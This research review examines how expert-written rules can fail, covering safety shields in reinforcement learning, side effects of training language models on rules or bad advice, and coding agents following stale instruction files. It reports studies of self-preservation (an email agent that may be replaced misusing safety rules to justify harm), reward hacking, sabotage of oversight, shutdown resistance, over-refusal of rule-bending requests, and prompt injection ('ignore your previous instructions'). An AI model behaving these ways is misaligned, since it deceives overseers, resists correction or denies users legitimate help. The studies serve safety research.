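A shield estimates how safe each action is and blocks those that are too risky. In the version that Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, $P(s,a)$ is the probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield allows the actions

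$$\{a : P(s,a)\ \ge\ 1-\theta\}$$

and if there are none, it falls back on

$$\{a : P(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'}P(s,a')-\kappa\}$$

that is, the safest action and any others within $\kappa$ of it. By default, Brorholt and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.05 and $\kappa$ to 0.01.

In an invented example, a lorry has dropped its load just ahead of a driverless car. The chance of harm is 60% if the car continues, 10% if it stops (because the vehicle behind may hit it), and 1% if it crosses a solid line into an empty lane. The shield allows only actions with at least a 95% chance of avoiding harm, so the car can only cross the line.

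Now an expert adds the rule "never cross a solid line". Crossing is no longer available, and neither remaining action reaches 95%, so the shield uses its fallback. Stopping is the safest remaining action, at 90%, and continuing is far more than one percentage point behind, so the shield makes the car stop. The chance of harm is 10%. Even without the fallback, the policy could only choose between stopping and continuing. If it continues with probability $q$, the chance of harm is $0.10+0.50q$, which is never below 10%. More training, a better reward or a larger network cannot reduce this minimum. Over 1,000 such events, the rule would cause about 90 additional cases of harm.

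The remedy depends on whether the shield has the wrong probabilities or the wrong definition of safety. Brorholt and colleagues deal with wrong probabilities by updating the shield's estimates as the agent gains experience. But if the expert has defined every position across the line as unsafe, crossing it remains a violation however much collision data the agent gathers.

Even correcting the probabilities is difficult, because a strict shield prevents the agent from collecting data that would show a blocked action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let their agents choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. When they limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agents stopped exploring once they had found one acceptable route and missed better ones in two of the five test environments. A developer might let an agent try blocked actions in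 a simulator but would be unlikely to allow it on a public road.

### Shields built on wrong assumptions

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) tests what happens when a hand-written specification makes a false assumption. In the first task, an agent controls a pump in a mine. One rule requires the pump to run when the water is high, and another requires it to stay off when there is methane, because the pump could ignite the gas. The specification assumed for simplicity that high water and methane never occur together. This was true in training but not in deployment, where the two rules sometimes conflicted and left the shield with no permitted action.

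The second task was the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The specification assumed that oxygen falls at a constant rate, but in deployment it fell twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The table shows how often each kind of agent complied with the rules:

| Method | Mine, training | Mine, deployment | Seaquest, training | Seaquest, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
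| Fixed shield | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Constrained training (two algorithms) | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Shield repaired during use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who looked only at the training results would have had no warning. Georgescu and colleagues judged compliance in the mine by a relaxed version of the rules that can be satisfied even when high water and methane coincide, so the deployment figures there are not the result of impossible requirements. In Seaquest, the constrained agents kept their oxygen at safe levels by being extremely cautious. They scored about 20 points in deployment, compared with 59 for the repaired shield, and their caution seems to have left enough margin to keep them safe despite the error.

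The repaired shield relies on a monitor that detects when an event contradicts a written assumption. A program then weakens that assumption and, if the rules can no longer all be satisfied, weakens a rule too. In the mine, it changed the first rule so that the pump need not run when there is methane. Weakening the methane rule instead would also have removed the contradiction, so an expert should still check which rule the program weakened. The method also works only if someone has written the assumption down and an event can visibly violate it. It would not detect the error in the solid-line rule, because a fallen load does not contradict "never cross a solid line".

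A shield's probabilities can also be wrong because they come from too little data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared shields that used the single best estimate of each probability with shields that prepared for the worst case within a range. With small or moderate amounts of data, the best-estimate shields often missed the required level of safety, though their agents earned high rewards. The worst-case shields met the required level, but their agents earned less, and when data were scarcest the researchers sometimes could not build a worst-case shield.

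The cautious shield's guarantee holds only if the ranges contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculated the ranges from samples, with 95% confidence that all of them did. If experts supplied the ranges instead, the guarantee would be much weaker, because experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. Ranges also don't help if the model leaves out a possible event. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification when the model's structure differs from the real environment's.

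### A mask that produced its own evidence

Software often applies a shield as a mask, which marks each action as allowed or blocked. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, calculates the risk of every action in every situation and applies the resulting mask at each training step. Because the mask is applied during training, it also determines what data the policy learns from.

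*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) shows how badly rules that restrict actions can fail. In the task, CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. Liu divided the possible situations into 256 cells and used a program to derive rules from the agent's behaviour. If the agent had taken the same action in a cell at least eight times, and on at least 70% of its visits to that cell, that action became the rule. A mask then forced the agent to take that action whenever it was in that cell. Every 50 episodes, the program derived the rules again from the full record, including the steps that the mask had forced.

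By the end, 68% of the observations supporting the rules came from steps where a rule had forced the agent's action. In a cell with a rule, the agent could no longer try the other action, so it could not produce evidence against the rule. Across eight agents and six rounds of revision, the program never withdrew a rule or changed the action that a rule required.

The mask also prevented the agents from learning on 36.7% to 74.4% of training steps. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, adjusts a policy through the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. When the mask forces an action, that probability is 1 and its logarithm is fixed at zero, so the step contributes nothing to the policy update.

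Liu then tested the masked agents with the rules still in force and again with the rules removed:

| Agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never masked | 327.0 |
| Masked in training, rules on in the test | 271.6 |
| Masked in training, rules removed for the test | 225.1 |

Removing the rules did not restore the performance that the agents would have had without them. Results varied widely between agents. With the rules on, three of the eight agents did better than their unmasked counterparts and five did worse, including all four whose counterparts reached the maximum of 500. When Liu removed the rules, one agent's score rose from 96 to 486 and another's fell from 500 to 218. The averages are rough because they come from only eight agents and one usable task.

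These rules recorded the habits of a half-trained agent, so the scores are weak evidence of how much harm an expert's rules would do. Under expert rules too, a REINFORCE policy learns nothing from a step with only one permitted action. But many expert rules forbid one action and leave several others, and the policy can still learn to choose among them. Experts also don't usually derive their rules automatically from a system's records. The same loop could arise more slowly if they review a rule using data from the system it restricts. In the solid-line example, the records would contain no crossings, and therefore none that had prevented a collision.

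### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Experts can show the system how they do a task, instead of writing a constraint, and let it infer what they avoid. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed this because many constraints are hard to express as mathematical functions. Drivers, for example, follow many unwritten common-sense rules. Demonstrations could also capture the sensible departures from guidelines that doctors make in practice but may leave out of their rubrics.

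A recent test shows how much is lost in the inference. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to recognise situations that resemble the demonstrations. In unfamiliar situations, the agent receives a penalty, and the method discourages it from expecting more reward than the demonstrators got in the most similar situation they encountered. The researchers compared SafeQIL with several alternatives, including VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint, and an ordinary agent with no constraint. Each entry gives the safety cost, followed by the reward:

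| Task | Human | No constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating among hazards | 0 / 11.4 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 63.0 / 21.9 |
| Circling within boundaries | 0 / 24.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 5.5 / 26.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 34.7 / −14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 0 / 7.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 55.8 / −9.1 |

The demonstrators incurred no cost on any task, but every agent trained on their demonstrations did. In the last two tasks, SafeQIL and VICRL became safer largely by failing at the task, although the human scores show that an agent could have been both safe and successful. In the navigation task, VICRL did worse than the unconstrained agent. That comparison is slightly unfair because VICRL builds on a different training algorithm, but VICRL also didn't improve on that algorithm's unconstrained cost of 57 to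 61.

Several constraints can explain the same demonstrations. A driver who never crosses a solid line in 40 recorded trips may believe that crossing one is always wrong, or may never have needed to steer around a fallen load. A system that treats any action missing from the demonstrations as unsafe would learn the same faulty rule as the expert who wrote "never cross a solid line". A system that allows unfamiliar actions more readily risks taking dangerous ones when their expected reward is high. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe this tension and designed SafeQIL to balance the two risks.

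Demonstrators also make mistakes, and a method that assumes their demonstrations are safe will learn those mistakes as acceptable behaviour. The results above don't show how serious this would be, since all the demonstrations were free of violations. Demonstrations don't include reasons, so an auditor has no wording to check and must work out what the agent has inferred from how it behaves.

### Barriers compared with scores

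Suppose crossing the solid line were penalised by 5 points instead of blocked, and causing harm were penalised by 100. After the lorry drops its load, crossing would lose 6 points on average and stopping would lose 10, so the policy would learn to cross. The larger penalty for harm would have corrected the expert's mistake. But the same policy would also cross the line on an ordinary day if that saved enough time to earn 6 points. A shield is meant to prevent crossings like that, although it would also prevent the crossing after the lorry drops its load.

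A shield blocks the actions it forbids even when they would earn slightly more reward, but a policy can still find situations that the shield doesn't cover. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield checked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agents took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. When it checked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe. In another environment, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. The expert who sets the lookahead therefore also decides how much performance to give up for safety, whether or not they realise it.

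A constraint on how often a self-driving car crosses the lane line, on average, still lets it cross to avoid a fallen load, as long as crossings are rare. But the trained policy uses its permitted crossings wherever they earn the most reward. If the reward doesn't reflect the danger of a fallen load, the car may use them up overtaking slow traffic.

Shields and penalties also differ in how a developer can correct them. A penalty changes the policy, so removing its effects requires more training. A shield is separate from the policy, and an engineer can delete a bad rule from it in minutes. But the policy has not been trained on the action that the rule blocked, and Liu's agents did worse on average when their rules were removed. The car would need further training before it could cross a solid line safely.

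## How a rule error spreads to cases the rule never covered

An engineer can delete a bad rule from a shield, but a rule used to train a language model may have wider effects. In the rubric experiments, the damage appeared on the rubric's own subject. For example, a medical rubric produced worse medical answers. Anthropic argues that a narrow rule can also change how a model behaves on subjects the rule never mentions.

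### Anthropic's hypothesis

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, imagine a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a user discusses an emotional topic. If Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule even when a referral wouldn't help the user, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about what the person needs. The constitution doesn't describe the consequences, but such a model might also hedge on a simple tax question or hide a mistake in code it had written.

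Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis directly by training a model on the referral rule and looking for the self-protective trait. The hypothesis depends on two claims that researchers have tested separately and in other settings. One is that training on narrow behaviour can change how a model represents itself, and that this affects unrelated behaviour. The other is that a model would learn self-protection from the referrals, when they could equally express caution or concern for the user.

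The first claim has good support. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from one belief about the self, such as being incapable or worthy, but rarely named the belief. They then gave the models a clinician-written questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation. On kinds of question the training had not covered, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

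The belief also affected behaviour. On factual questions that the models were able to get right, models trained to react as if they were incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained to react as if they were capable. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift in questionnaire answers. Mixing in reactions based on a second belief weakened the shift, so a faulty rule might have less influence on a model's character if most of the other training data supported different beliefs.

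But every reaction in a set came from the same belief, so the models had little to interpret, whereas referrals to a therapist are more ambiguous.

### The same examples with different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They wrote conversations in which an assistant says it prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese.

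The researchers wrote one specification that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents discussing each specification, a stage they call model spec midtraining because it comes between general pre-training and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The affordability copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed weaker versions of these values, so the cheese conversations contributed too.

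By analogy, the same thousand referrals could produce different models, depending on the reason given in the accompanying documents. A model might become more careful about missing information if the documents explained that an assistant can't see how ill someone is, or self-protective in the way Anthropic fears if they explained that the company wanted to avoid liability. A developer who checked only the conversations could not tell which reason the model had learned.

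It is less clear how long the effect of such documents lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well in fictional scenarios, and another copy on documents about systems behaving badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two copies still differed on questions close to the documents. On more realistic tests they mostly didn't differ, and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour sometimes did better.

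In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning. However, their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. OpenAI's documents described what fictional systems did, while Anthropic's also discussed the values its own model should have. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar procedure with Gemini 3 Flash, in which the later fine-tuning on conversations instilled traits that carried over to new situations.

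### Broad misalignment from wrong advice

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The experiments used wrong answers rather than wrong rules, and the researchers made those answers wrong on purpose. An expert who writes a faulty rule, however, is trying to help and usually gets most cases right.

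In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked them 44 unrelated or loosely related questions. The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, but those trained on wrong answers often showed malicious intent or recommended illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

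Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong advice. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. Even so, subtle errors were at least about as harmful, and experts are more likely to miss them. Some of the obviously wrong answers read like advice never to see a doctor. A reviewer would probably catch that, but could overlook a plausible mistake about when to see one.

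Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles Anthropic's hypothesis. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, some of whom give bad advice. Training on bad advice strengthens those characters, along with their other habits. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters, which they call the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. This supports the idea that a narrow fault can spread to other subjects through a character. But an overcautious referral rule might not strengthen a morally questionable character. It might strengthen a different kind, or none at all.

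Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, it became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became more so. The model received only a score, as it would with a rubric, but nobody would write a rule this wrong by accident. A more realistic comparison is their experiment in which models learned to cheat on real coding tasks by exploiting a flawed check. Those models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

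### How much correct data prevents the spread

Most expert-written rule sets contain far more good rules than bad ones, so the effect of mixing correct and incorrect data matters. Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect data in a fixed total of 6,000 examples. In health, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. In computer code, it appeared only when 75% were insecure. In both fields, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% incorrect data, before any misalignment showed up in the tests.

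In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that such tests can miss a large change. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful answers. He then asked whether it would decline to seek more resources, access or autonomy than a task required, a subject unrelated to medicine. The table shows how far the share of aligned answers fell, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. It includes Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase:

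| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

The 4.7-point fall is too small for the test to detect reliably, but the larger ones are clear. With 75% harmful data, Qwen seemed unaffected as long as it could reason first. With reasoning switched off, it gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, up from 2% with reasoning on. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its safety tests and then misbehave in use. The experiment covers only two small models, and Kaplan chose this subject because a preliminary run showed a clear shift there, although an overall score across seven subjects had not moved.

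The absolute number of wrong answers seems to matter less than how much correct data surrounds them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and roughly 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples alone, about 300, did as much harm. Removing the 20% that the researchers estimated to be most influential from the full set lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Other models were most sensitive to different examples, so a developer can't assume that data that did little harm to one model will be safe for another.

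Correct data can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned by learning insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which left almost no misalignment. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject may therefore remove the errors that spread beyond a faulty rule's own subject, but leave more errors within that subject than examples from it would.

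### How far a behaviour travels

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how often a behaviour learned on one subject appears on another. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively, and varied the amount and strength of training. For most pairs of subjects, the results fell close to a single line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

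Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is how often the behaviour appears on the trained subject, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is how often it appears on the other subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to the corresponding point on a normal distribution, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's intercept and slope. With an invented intercept of −0.5 and slope of 0.6, a model that gave unsafe advice on 90% of medical questions would also give it on about 61% of home repair questions. If the medical rate were 50%, the home repair rate would be about 31%.

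Weaker training reduced the spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less well. Changing only the last few layers of the network made unsafe advice spread less relative to how well the models learned it. A developer might use this to limit the spread of a suspect rule, but it made no difference for flattery. Models that learned to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as often on financial, security and sports questions, however the researchers trained them.

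This difference may affect how completely rule errors spread. A mistake about a particular drug concerns one set of facts, but a rule about when to refer, reassure or refuse teaches a way of treating the user, as flattery does. If the analogy holds, an error in such a rule would spread more completely than a mistake about a drug. But Mukherjee and colleagues tested only two behaviours, and the line for unsafe advice was less reliable at predicting the results of a model left out of the fit.

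### Side effects of training on a constitution

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 study, comes closer to testing written rules. The researchers used 11 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on a different constitution. Each constitution was a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements describing a trait, such as humour, goodness, sarcasm or, as a deliberate test, misalignment. Language models compared the versions' answers to moral dilemmas, judging them against each of the 11 constitutions. The researchers converted the verdicts to ratings like the Elo scores used in chess and measured how each version's ratings differed from the original model's.

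Training usually worked as intended, and models gained an average of 156 points on the constitution they were trained on. But training on any constitution except goodness lowered the goodness score, even when the trait was being loving. Most surprisingly, the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. These gains mean that the judges' overall trust in the two models as examples of misalignment rose to about 2.2 and 1.9 times the original level, respectively.

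The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the researchers put the sarcasm constitution in the original model's prompt instead of training on it. Judges saw the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance. Several constitutions raised the goodness score when used as prompts. Putting a questionable rule in the prompt may therefore be less likely to harm unrelated behaviour than training on it, and it is easier to undo.

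Something other than the constitutions' content may explain the lower goodness scores. Qwen's makers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so almost any further training might have weakened those qualities. The study also used only one small model for these comparisons. Its scoring method gives more weight to judges that themselves score highly on the constitution being tested, which is doubtful when that constitution describes misalignment.

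*Context Awareness* reports that when versions of Qwen trained on these same 11 traits were then fine-tuned on harmful data, all of them became less severely misaligned than a version without character training. The results were mostly similar for Llama 3.1 8B, except that sarcasm training made it far more vulnerable.

People who read training data can miss such effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets, created to look ordinary but cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86%. Because the datasets were built to be surprising, they don't show how often ordinary data has side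 effects. But Ye and colleagues also mention a real case in which Anthropic discovered, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model more dishonest. A specialist who approves a set of business or medical rules would have little reason to check whether training on them makes a model dishonest.

### Explicit rules or reasons and judgement

If rules can spread in this way, developers must decide whether to write more of them or rely on explanations. OpenAI makes a strong case for detailed public rules. With them, users and outside critics can tell whether a behaviour is a defect or an intended choice, and the company has to make any change explicit. Intelligence alone isn't enough to determine what a model should refuse, because people disagree about the values involved. A model also rarely knows a user's full circumstances, so a specific rule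 can make its answers more consistent than case-by-case judgement would. Rules are also easier to test, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's specification.

Explicit rules are also easier to audit. When a model handles emotional conversations badly because of the referral rule, an auditor can find the sentence and correct it, whereas there is no such sentence to correct when the cause is the model's poor judgement. But detailed text creates more room for conflict, and Zhang and colleagues found thousands of cases of contradiction or ambiguity in model specifications.

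Anthropic argues that no author can anticipate every situation. A model that understands why people refer others to professionals could work out the usual rule for itself and recognise that someone beside a collapsed parent needs immediate instructions. Askell and Carlsmith add that unexplained rules may generalise worse. They concede that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate, and favour firm rules where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. OpenAI's specification also includes broad goals and considerations to weigh, so the companies' approaches differ mainly in emphasis.

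Li and colleagues compared three specifications they wrote around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added reasons, and the third added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They trained two Qwen models on equal amounts of material from each specification, then placed them in scenarios where an AI agent handling company email learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by causing harm.

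Some models engaged in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, which means reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. For example, a model might argue that a rule about preventing harm requires it to leak company secrets, because its replacement could be less safe. (This example is invented.) The rates depended heavily on the specification:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
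|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Adding reasons and adding subrules also each reduced harmful behaviour overall. Reasons prevented policy misuse better than subrules did, and extra text can't explain the difference because the two specifications were the same length.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit from including reasons in training examples. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which an assistant turns down a chance to behave unethically. Examples that mostly showed the right action lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its values and ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well,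 but only after Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

These results favour explaining rules over stating them without reasons, although both studies come from researchers working with Anthropic, which already preferred that approach. They don't show that judgement can replace rules, since the best specification in Li and colleagues' comparison kept all five rules. Both studies also used rules and reasons that were meant to be sound, and neither tested whether a model given reasons would notice that a rule was wrong, or would follow a wrong rule more faithfully because the explanation was persuasive.

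A mistaken reason could also spread further than the rule it supports. In the cheese experiment, the models adopted whichever explanation the researchers supplied. Suppose an expert justified the referral rule by writing that people in distress can't judge what is good for them. A model that learned this reason might override users' decisions about money, work or relationships, none of which the rule mentions. If the expert later deleted the rule but kept the explanation, a model trained to derive rules from reasons could arrive at the same rule again.

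## What trained agents do when a rule in front of them is wrong

The experiments on rules and reasons do not show whether a model would recognise a wrong rule when it reads one. Research on AI agents, models that act through tools such as a file editor or an email account, comes closer to answering this. Agents read many of their rules while they work, in a message, a handbook or a project file. When one of these rules is wrong, an agent may obey it without noticing, notice and obey anyway, work around it, or stop and tell someone. The most direct evidence comes from programming, where written instructions often become outdated and researchers can check every step an agent took. Most of these instructions concern how to build software, not safety, so the evidence mostly shows how agents treat a faulty rule when little is at stake.

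### Obeying without noticing

Coding agents read a project's instruction file at the start of each session. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md. Developers record in these files how to test the software, where its parts are and which conventions to follow, but often forget to update them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 projects.

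Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three real but outdated instructions by having two Claude models fix bugs in the projects they came from. The agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, and an outdated folder from a list of steps for adding a component in 55 of 80. They never used the third instruction, which gave the outdated location of a piece of code, because no task required that file. The agent mentioned the instruction file first in only 2 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, so someone reading the log would struggle to trace the mistake to its source.

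The test command failed without running any tests because the old folder no longer existed. But the agents had passed its output to a second command that shortened it, so the computer reported only that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair ran no tests. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a developer who looked only at success rates would not have found the outdated instruction.

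Correcting the instructions solved the problem. Deleting them was less reliable, because in 20 of 80 runs on the component tasks the agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares real instruction files with the changes that agents made to the projects. Agents followed the files more often than not, but they obeyed some instructions consistently and others never. A stale instruction does no harm if agents ignore it, but its author can't assume they will.

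An agent may also miss a fault because its instructions don't allow it to object. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with no correct option, such as whether 0 + 0 is 1 or 4, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the right answer anyway. On simple sums, GPT-4o never passed and Claude 3 Opus passed 2.5% of the time, although both scored 100% when one of the options was right. Llama 3.1-405B passed 42.5% of the time. Two smaller models did about as badly on medical questions as on arithmetic.

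Many of the failures seem to happen because the models don't check. Scores rose a lot when the researchers let models reason before answering, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost zero to 99% when they warned it in the prompt that the right answer might be missing. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Training also raised the pass rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Qwen2-Math-7B's pass rate fell from 99% to 16% after it was trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. DeepSeekMath-7B's fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after preference training. People make the same mistake, which matters if they also supply the training data. Of 50 volunteers taking a 30-question quiz, 14 missed all three questions that had no valid answer.

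### Noticing the fault and obeying anyway

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require progress messages to use the "print" command, while the code used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex CLI added a feature to each project, in 320 runs. Half of the runs included an extra sentence, discussed below. In the other half, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code.

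| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the stale file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs in which the final reply named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Claude Code noticed the conflict between the instruction file and the existing code nearly every time, and usually obeyed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", blaming the code for the mismatch. Codex CLI mostly followed the file without comment. In the 20 runs where Codex CLI rewrote existing code, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

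Xu and Wu attribute this to the way each piece of information reaches the model. Claude Code and Codex CLI put the instruction file in a message that carries instructions, but the model sees the existing code only as tool output, the text that comes back when it opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output because otherwise anyone could take control of an agent by hiding a line such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives tool output no authority. The same ranking places a stale instruction above the code that contradicts it.

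Xu and Wu used the same ranking to remedy the problem. They added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to point out each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote existing code any more, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

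This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a direct order to follow the code might work whatever the cause. The agents may also have been right to follow the file. Xu and Wu decided that the file was outdated, but a team might equally write down a new convention before converting its old code. In that case, the order to follow the code would lead the agent to ignore a sound rule. The medical equivalent would be telling a model to follow what doctors do whenever it differs from the guideline, which would preserve their mistakes along with their sensible adjustments.

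*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports 39 trials in which agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in every decision. The researchers then swapped the two, so that the standard required the clearly worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the standard, even when it had them store amounts of money in a form that can introduce rounding errors. But Xu and Wu found that Claude Code followed the stale file in fewer than half of its choices about money, so some agents may weigh the consequences of a rule at least a little.

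A model can also defer to a bad rule that binds someone else. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models would help users get around rules that don't deserve compliance. They group the reasons into four families:

- The authority is illegitimate. It may have seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction.
- The content is defective, for instance because the rule is arbitrary, unfair or obsolete.
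- The rule is sound, but the authority applies it unfairly, perhaps retroactively or only to some people.
- The rule is sound and the authority applies it properly, but the user has a compelling reason for an exception, such as an urgent need.

The researchers had a model write 1,290 cases, including control cases with just and properly applied rules, and collected responses from 18 model configurations from seven families. The models failed to help in 75.4% of responses to cases with a bad rule and 95.8% of responses to control cases, so they treated good and bad rules differently, but not by much. In 57.5% of responses to bad rules, the model considered whether the rule deserved to be followed, compared with 4.5% for the controls. More than half of the refusals included such reasoning.

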